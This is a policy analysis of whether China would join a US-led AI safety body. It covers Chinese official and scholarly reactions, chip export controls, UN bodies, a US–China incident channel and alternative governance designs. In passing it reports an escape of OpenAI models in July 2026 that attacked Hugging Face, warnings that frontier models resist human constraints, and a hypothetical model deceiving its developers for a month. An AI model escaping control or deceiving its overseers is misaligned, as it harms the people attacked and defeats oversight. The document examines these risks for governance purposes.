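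The ministry came closest to a reply in September. On the 14th, after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower frontier development, Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo may have been objecting less to slowing down than to Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. The next day Guo was milder. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI under control and said that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone.

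On 22 September, the day after OpenAI called for global standards under American leadership, a reporter asked Guo about AI governance and possible talks between the two presidents. According to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026), he said that all parties should work together and that China had repeatedly stated its position, but he did not mention OpenAI.

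### Two replies from Tsinghua

Chinese scholars have been more direct. In August, Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, discussed OpenAI's June blueprint in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (肖, 2026, *美国AI治理缘何陷入分歧*). Xiao accepts that AI companies should contribute their expertise but argues that taking part in governance is different from leading it. Governments answer to laws and political oversight, and international organizations get their authority from their members, but people outside the United States have no reliable way to influence an American company's board.

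Xiao's remedies include independent audits and more outside supervision, which OpenAI also wants. Six weeks later, Altman made a similar point to the Security Council about accountability. A forum run by governments would partly meet Xiao's objection, but if one government led it, people in other countries would still have little say.

Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, is more suspicious of Washington. In *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, Xue (2026) accuses technologically leading countries of presenting a technology blockade as governance. Xue also complains that the network of AI safety institutes, which OpenAI wants to build on, is not inclusive. As a result, evaluators in different countries cannot easily check each other's conclusions about the same model.

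But Xue wants WAICO to do much of the work that OpenAI's proposed body would do. He suggests that it start with mutual recognition of safety evaluations, and that its first working groups deal with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. If China took this advice, it would need a US-led body less, though WAICO would still lack the American laboratories, whose models most need testing.

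### The principles China would apply

China's principles have changed little since its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, the Chinese government called for equal rights for states, a role for the UN, and respect from AI suppliers for other countries' sovereignty and laws. It also opposed drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups and using "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls.

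Xi Jinping restated most of this in Shanghai in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he said no single nation should dominate AI and objected to "overstretching" national security. He also wanted governments to recognize the UN's important role and to align their rules and technical standards, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (2026). Altman had also written that month that no country should dominate AI, but he proposed a forum led by the United States.

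The ministry applied the same principles to November's San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reports. She could say almost exactly the same about a forum built on "democratic values". In August a reporter had asked another spokesperson, Lin Jian, about American plans for the June statement on AI opportunity. Lin defended countries' right to choose their own AI partners and called for respect for their "digital sovereignty", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

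Some of these principles are more flexible than others. In late September a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that China was moving toward the American model of governance. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel but welcomed the bilateral talks, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xue would also leave the most sensitive subjects to talks between major powers or small groups of countries. China set up WAICO outside the UN, so it would be inconsistent for it to insist that every AI body belong to the UN.

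Beijing would find it harder to give up equality, because the label "US-led" openly contradicts it. OpenAI's executives could drop the label without losing much, but they would find it harder to let Chinese officials help write the rules from the start.

### The dispute over chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but by 2026 it was allowing some. Regulations issued that January require sellers to pay the US government a share of the revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best.

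That is a large number. The H200 calculates about as fast as the older H100, about 32,000 of which could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. One buyer's full allowance could do it in

90 days × 32,000 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 38 days.

By late May, however, Nvidia had not delivered any of these chips. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysts also blame the American conditions, since Chinese officials worry that chips passing through the United States could have hidden access built in. The wider grievance remained in November, when *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, complained of successive rounds of unilateral export controls.

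Chinese officials have several reasons to see a US-led safety body as an extension of these controls. Altman's forum would provide technology to countries that follow the rules, which is close to what the Fudan analysts call "conditional approval". The analysts expect China to reject such approval as a substitute for fair market access. Treasury Secretary Bessent told reporters around the May summit that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". OpenAI recommended tighter chip controls in its June blueprint.

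Safety rules and export controls can overlap. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about the same threshold that California later used for safety. The Trump administration withdrew the restriction before companies had to comply. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute still described a similar control as American policy in 2026. The institute was apparently mistaken, but its error shows how easily a Chinese reader could take a safety threshold for a trade barrier.

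Using security features in chips for verification would raise the same suspicion. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. A safety body that used American chips to monitor Chinese laboratories would need Chinese engineers to examine the chips' design, and might also need equivalent Chinese chips in American data centers.

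Washington could fairly reply that China also uses export controls, most obviously on rare earths. Beijing's objection to such controls is therefore partly about who imposes them. But Beijing will probably stay out of the safety body if it believes, even wrongly, that the body is another way to hold back Chinese AI.

### China's record in bodies that others founded

China has often joined organizations that the United States or its allies helped to create. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. It also joined APEC two years after its founding and was the group's 2026 host. The cases below are more recent or closer to what OpenAI has proposed.

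| Arrangement | Origin | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | 1995, successor to a postwar trade agreement | Joined in 2001 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1970s, seven supplier countries | Joined in 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, the G7 countries | Applied in 2004, not admitted |
| Basel Committee | 1974, central banks of rich countries | Joined in 2009 |
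| Artemis Accords | 2020, led by the United States | Never joined |

Beijing seems to object much less to exclusive groups when it has a full voice in them. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, even though many developing countries have resented the group as exclusive. The group decides by consensus, and since 2016 China has used this rule to help keep India out. China has also applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, another exclusive group.

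China has also accepted unequal terms when the benefits were large enough. To enter the World Trade Organization, it let other members use special safeguards against its exports for 12 years. In return, it got secure access to their markets.

The closest parallel to Altman's forum is the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that the United States drafted with partners. The Wolf Amendment already restricted NASA's cooperation with China, and China did not sign the accords. In 2021 it announced a lunar research station with Russia, then began recruiting other countries to join. WAICO, which already has members, could have a similar role in AI.

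China was also much weaker when it joined the trade and nuclear groups. It now founds its own organizations, so its record between 2001 and 2009 is only a rough guide to what it would do today.

### Working with others on AI risk

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no organization and no duties. The next day, Britain reached an agreement on testing models with a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China. China's signature shows that it will discuss extreme risks in a forum hosted by an American ally, but not that it will let foreigners test Chinese models.

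Chinese scientists have gone further. China nominated the researcher Zeng Yi to the panel that advised on the International AI Safety Report, a shared assessment published in January 2025. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western experts, including Xue, agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. OpenAI raised a similar concern about recursive self-improvement in September 2026.

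MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the Bletchley Declaration and a Chinese expert's warning about existential risks from models that learn to deceive. MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. The evidence is real, but scientists' statements are a better guide to what Chinese experts would say in a joint body than to whether their government would join it.

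### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

*Qiushi* published its essay on AI governance on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The journal warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website reprinted the passage on 27 November.

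The warning is a single sentence at the end of a long paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The *Qiushi* essay later criticizes unnamed countries for bypassing the UN, forming clubs and exporting a single standard of values, and argues that this has damaged trust between major powers and made joint risk assessment harder. An official could therefore cite the essay in favor of international cooperation on AI safety and against joining a US-led body.

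*Qiushi* reports that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that conflicting rules on reporting and disclosure delayed the response. OpenAI proposed common incident standards in September to fix much the same problem. The Chinese institute that contrasted WAICO with the American approach also lists common civilian technical standards among six areas where cooperation is still possible. China could accept such standards without accepting American leadership, especially if an existing international standards body published them.

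### How seriously China's leaders take catastrophic risk

China specialists disagree about what such warnings mean. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read the essay as the journal's own view. The meaning of its key term is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The essay does not call for a slowdown.

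Specialists had already debated Xi's July speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentaries from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. But she doubted that this proved he was concerned about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

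Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" among Chinese officials. She thinks they treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and have taken it up as the country's developers approach the frontier. A country that wants to lead also has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

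Xi's wish to keep control could lead him both to want safety rules and to refuse foreign inspectors. The rules Beijing sets at home would be better evidence. The government published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers can publish. If Beijing begins to hold back capable models for safety reasons, even though this hurts its own companies, the more optimistic view that it might accept a US-led body will be much easier to believe.

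### What China would gain by joining

Access to chips would be the most tangible benefit, but its value to Beijing is hard to judge. Chinese developers would probably welcome more chips, but their government is trying to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. Chinese companies already supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. The safety body also could not grant access itself, because Washington would have to loosen its export controls and could later tighten them again.

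A guaranteed seat would be easier to provide. It would give China a vote on standards that American laboratories had to meet, and under a consensus rule like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, China could also block standards it disliked. Washington would probably resist granting either power, but without at least a vote, Beijing would have little reason to prefer the US-led body to its own.

The two countries could also share the leadership, as they did on a less sensitive subject in 2021, when the US Treasury and China's central bank began co-chairing the G20's working group on sustainable finance. Shared leadership would largely solve the problem of American leadership, but it could embarrass Beijing in front of WAICO's other members. In June Mao Ning said that AI should not be "owned by major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), and a forum run by the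 two largest AI powers would look a lot like such ownership.

WAICO already gives China a headquarters, founder status and a friendly audience, with few obligations. It may also bring commercial benefits. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Chinese regulatory standards would lower barriers for Chinese AI exporters and raise costs for American ones. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, adds that China has benefited from distrust of American suppliers since Washington ordered foreign access to Anthropic's models cut off, though it later reversed the order. Schaefer is more cautious because China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have not been very successful.

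China could join another body without leaving WAICO, and WAICO cannot provide everything China needs. American developers are still ahead, so the first serious loss of control over an AI system could well happen in an American laboratory. WAICO cannot make that laboratory warn China, but a US-led body with good incident reporting could. For a government that fears losing control of AI, this may be the best reason to join. However, Beijing could also get such warnings through a direct agreement with Washington, without accepting American leadership.

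## Direct talks, UN bodies and other arrangements both powers might accept

The United States and China have already begun arranging to warn each other directly about AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in May, September and November 2026. Their officials have started a dialogue and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel needs a headquarters or a secretary-general, so the two governments have not had to settle who leads.

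### The Beijing summit in May

American and Chinese officials had held government talks on AI once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to Fudan University. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025.

China's foreign ministry announced four days after the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed there to launch a new dialogue between their governments. Trump was vaguer, saying they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent, who speaks for the United States in these talks, expected a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

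Both governments can easily share that aim, because it doesn't require them to restrain their own laboratories. Achieving it is harder, because criminals can download open-weight models, and many of the best ones are Chinese. A serious protocol would therefore have to cover releases that Beijing promotes as a benefit to developing countries.

Specialists writing for DigiChina after the summit saw only an "uncertain promise" in the new channels. Neither side had published an agenda. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington but had not yet set dates.

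### September: a dialogue, a channel and a refusal

Roytburg reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York shortly before the visit, in the week that Bessent proposed the incident notifications. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

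The trade talks give AI a regular place on the agenda of two senior officials. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks on AI safety, and trade negotiators don't test AI models.

The presidents endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists it seventh. Under the plan, the two sides would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

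The White House published nearly the same text as the Chinese version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. The American version promises the next exchange "by" November and refers to "Super Intelligence". The administration uses that term for all AI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems beyond human ability.

On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Trump says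 working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump did not cancel the agreement, though these remarks seem to contradict it. In November, Bessent said he had established the dialogue "at President Trump's direction". Trump was probably rejecting joint rules and shared technology, while accepting contact that places no burden on American companies. This distinction suggests how much Washington would accept in each of the designs below.

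### November: Shenzhen

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would protect both countries from shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and give each side a direct channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that officials would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, with no commitment to slow development.

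Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less precise, because a person could be involved by approving each strike or by approving a list of 500 targets in a minute.

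BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without explaining what they are. BigGo is a news aggregator, and Bessent's more specific account is the better source. The presidents still differed in public, with Xi urging the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposing global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

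The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the summit, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new curbs could test the improvement in relations. By early December there was no clear public sign that the dialogue's November session had taken place. The two presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel still lacks

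A hotline needs a threshold for alerts, people to answer it and an agreed response. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Washington and Beijing have had trouble with hotlines before. Their leaders have had a direct line since 1998, but when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach senior people in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases the equipment worked, but Chinese officials did not want to talk yet.

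Governments must also learn of an incident before they can report it. California's law on frontier AI generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. An escaped model could do a great deal of damage in 15 days, and the US government might not know about it when a warning to China would be most useful.

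The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a test case for the channel. One of their targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models but was blocked by their safeguards. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. It is unclear whether an attack of this size would have met the channel's threshold. If Chinese computers had been among the targets, Beijing would certainly have wanted to know whether the attack was an accident or an American operation.

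The best argument for the channel is that it can keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, even though it cannot stop a model. The government receiving the warning must still believe it, and an attacker would have an obvious reason to call a deliberate attack an accident.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN offers each power a place to discuss AI without accepting the other's leadership. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

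The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss cooperation and exchange experience.

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, which is the most any country may have.

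Tanner and colleagues report that all 193 UN members had a seat when the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The United States sent only an adviser, while China had backed both the panel and the Dialogue since 2025 and had more reason to want the meeting to succeed.

The panel presented its first report there, covering seven areas from AI science to child safety. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. Even so, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and fellow academics argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

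The Dialogue produced discussion and proposals. Secretary-General Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centers to run on renewable energy by 2030, but governments did not have to accept either. Some participants in a later Brookings meeting thought the Geneva session had given developing countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

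Compared with the bodies that OpenAI and China want, the UN route is strongest on leadership and membership and much weaker on function and verification. The UN panel works from existing research, so it cannot demand records of an unreleased model, and neither UN body can inspect anyone.

The United States has no veto in the UN General Assembly, so it could not stop the panel from starting work. But a majority vote there cannot make American AI laboratories cooperate, so a body that needed access to their models would again depend on the US government.

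The United States and China have found common ground on AI at the UN, at least under Biden and on non-binding resolutions that required little. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on capacity building. The General Assembly adopted both.

### When a shared body is the only one both would join

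A ranking example with invented scores helps explain when two rivals would accept a common organization. "None" scores zero and means that no body includes both powers, even if each runs a club without the other. A government joins any body it scores above zero.

| Outcome | Washington's score | Beijing's score |
|---|---|---|
| US-led body | 6 | −2 |
| Chinese-led body | −3 | 6 |
| Shared body | 2 | 3 |
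| None | 0 | 0 |

Beijing and Washington each refuse a body led by the other, but both accept the shared body, although it is neither side's favorite. This result depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Each power ranks its own body first, then a shared one, then none, and its rival's last. If both always put their own body first, no other pair of rankings makes the shared body the only one both would join. If Beijing preferred a US-led body to none, for example, both powers would accept that body too.

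Now suppose that Washington's score for the shared body has two parts, a gain in safety and a cost to the American lead:

4 − 2 = 2.

If American officials decide that sharing would cost them 5 instead of 2, the score becomes

4 − 5 = −1.

The United States now prefers having no global AI organization to sharing one with China. By refusing to join, it blocks a shared organization regardless of China's position. No voting rule can solve this, because voting rules apply only after a country has joined.

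Several changes could make an agreement acceptable to both governments. A frightening incident could raise the safety gain from 4 to 6 and make Washington's score positive again. Beijing could offer something that Washington values at more than 1 and that lowers Beijing's own score by less than 3, such as a crackdown on distillation through false accounts. Or the founders could narrow the body's role. A warning channel might have a safety gain of only 2 but drawbacks of 1, so Washington would accept it.

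Trump's words in September fit the ranking in which Washington blocks a shared body, but he accepted the channel, which fits the smaller version. China's statements suggest that it would prefer an equal body to none. China could change its position if the body's inspectors wanted to enter Chinese laboratories, so either power could block a demanding design.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and that this threat could deter such a bid much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. Officials who trust this kind of deterrence may see less need for an organization. But deterrence has much the same verification problem as an agreement, because a rival must notice a dangerous project in time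 to sabotage it, and a mistaken strike could start a war.

### Four designs without a single leader

The table compares four possible designs by leadership, membership, function and verification. Neither government has officially proposed any of them, although the incident channel is a first step toward the fourth.

| Design | Leadership | Membership | Function | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
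| Joint US–Chinese leadership | Shared, so either can block | Both powers first, others later | Potentially everything, including limits on training | Potentially strong, if both admit inspectors |
| Two bodies that recognize each other's tests | Each power leads its own | Each power's partners | Testing and certification | Each side can retest the other's models |
| Network of technical institutes | Neutral or rotating | Agencies and experts | Test methods and research | None of its own |
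| Agreement on one danger | Not needed | Two countries are enough | Warnings, or a ban on one use | Depends on the danger |

### Joint leadership

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. Other members won some changes, and it opened for signature the next year. India, which sat on the committee, refused to sign because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. A joint US–Chinese draft on AI would invite the same complaint.

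The United States and China already belong to ITER, a large project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, which neither country leads. The other members are the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction costs, and the others cover about 9% each. Members provide most of their share as components rather than cash, and they have access to the results. ITER has survived years of bad relations among its members, but fusion is not yet a commercial race, and the project is far behind schedule.

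In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed three linked institutions for AI. A research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would bring scientists together to work on the final steps toward human-level AI. A monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency would watch for unsafe projects, and a broader body like the UN would let many countries decide how to use the technology.

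Hassabis's plan has an advantage over a purely regulatory body because it offers governments research as well as restrictions. Separating the institutions would also keep the scientists from inspecting themselves. But the plan doesn't settle how the United States and China would share control, and the research center would need the industry's most valuable knowledge. Trump's remark about not opening up when you are ahead applies fully to the center. Washington could more easily accept the monitor, provided its inspectors did not carry American methods to China.

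In November 2025, MIRI published a far more restrictive plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and about 320 H100 chips could reach it in 90 days. To find clusters that small, the coalition would track AI chips and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

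MIRI's proposal covers verification more completely than the others here, but it is also the most demanding. Its drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist. The plan would stop much of the research the American lead depends on, so the ranking example treats it as a very large sacrifice for Washington. It would become plausible only if both governments came to believe that superintelligence would endanger them no matter who built it.

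Another weakness of joint leadership is that an unrelated dispute can stop the work. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States. The AI dialogue that began in 2024 ended with a change of US president. An AI body led by both countries would need a secretariat that could keep testing models and receiving reports while the two governments were not speaking.

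### Two bodies that recognize each other's tests

The powers could instead keep separate organizations that accept each other's test results. A US-led group would test American models, and WAICO or a Chinese institute would test Chinese ones. The two organizations would first agree on methods, and each would keep the right to check the other's results. Xue Lan has suggested that WAICO begin with mutual recognition of safety evaluations.

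In aviation, a working precedent is the 2017 agreement that lets the American and Chinese authorities rely on much of each other's work when approving aircraft, while each keeps the final decision. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020, and China waited another year.

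For AI, this design would avoid almost all of the dispute over leadership. Other countries, such as Kazakhstan and Kenya, could rely on certificates from both bodies and would not have to choose between them. It would also give WAICO a safety function, which China has not yet announced for it.

Each side would find it hard to trust the other's first test, because each body would be under pressure to pass its own country's best models. A closed model is also harder for a foreign evaluator to examine than a wing is for an aircraft regulator. Because there are few frontier models, the two sides could retest all those released publicly, but not those a laboratory keeps for itself, which may be the most dangerous. The design is therefore better suited to consumer safety and trade than to the risks of a race toward superintelligence.

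### A network of technical institutes

American and Chinese engineers already write AI standards together on the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and each participating country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. This has not kept China away, probably because the secretariat organizes the work without controlling the result.

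In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Should Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examine whether joint safety research by rival states would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable subjects. Joint work on verification would also help prepare for a stronger agreement, which would need verification more than anything else.

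Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues set out a research program for it in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on security features inside chips and two on separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each layer had only an even chance of catching a violation, and the layers really were independent, all six would miss it only once in

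2⁶ = 64 cases.

In practice, the layers would be less independent than that, because a government determined to cheat could attack several at once. Baker and colleagues also stress that some of the technology does not exist yet or still needs testing. But American and Chinese engineers could build prototypes and try to defeat them together without exchanging any frontier models.

A network of AI safety institutes would be the easiest of these bodies to start. China could join the existing one, or both countries could work through a neutral host such as Singapore. Singapore's 2025 conference on AI safety research brought together scientists from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of research priorities. But institutes can only recommend limits, and a network that avoids everything sensitive could produce good manuals without slowing the competition between laboratories.

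### An agreement on one danger

The US and Chinese governments have made the most progress by addressing one danger at a time, including nuclear decisions, military decisions and AI incidents, without agreeing on how to govern AI in general. A good subject for such an agreement is a danger that both governments fear and neither expects to gain from. Ideally, each government could also tell if the other violated the agreement.

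Neither the US nor the Chinese president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But neither country will let foreigners examine the software in its command system, so neither can verify by inspection that the other is keeping a promise to leave nuclear decisions to humans. The promise is still useful, since officers and engineers on both sides can cite it when they oppose a proposal to give those decisions to AI.

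Biological weapons seem a more promising subject for agreement. Amodei's plan begins with a ban on using AI to make them. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The United States and China are both parties to the convention, which already bans such weapons however a country makes them.

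The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it. A new promise about AI would add little unless outsiders could check compliance. The US and Chinese governments might require developers to test models for biological risks before release, and companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Inspectors could audit the testing and the screening without seeing how a model was trained. Open-weight models would still be a problem, because users can remove their safeguards.

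The duty to report nuclear accidents is the closest existing model for the new channel. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency passes on the warnings. The United States and China both joined the convention.

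Other countries can partly check whether a government is meeting such a duty. Radiation crosses borders, so a government that hides a large nuclear accident can expect its neighbors to find out. An escaped AI system that attacked Chinese networks from American servers would also leave traces in China, and Washington would look worse if it had said nothing than if it had promptly warned Beijing. This check doesn't work for an incident that stays inside a laboratory. News of a model that deceived its developers for a month before they caught it might be the most useful warning of all, but Beijing would hear of it only if the company told Washington and Washington chose to pass it on.
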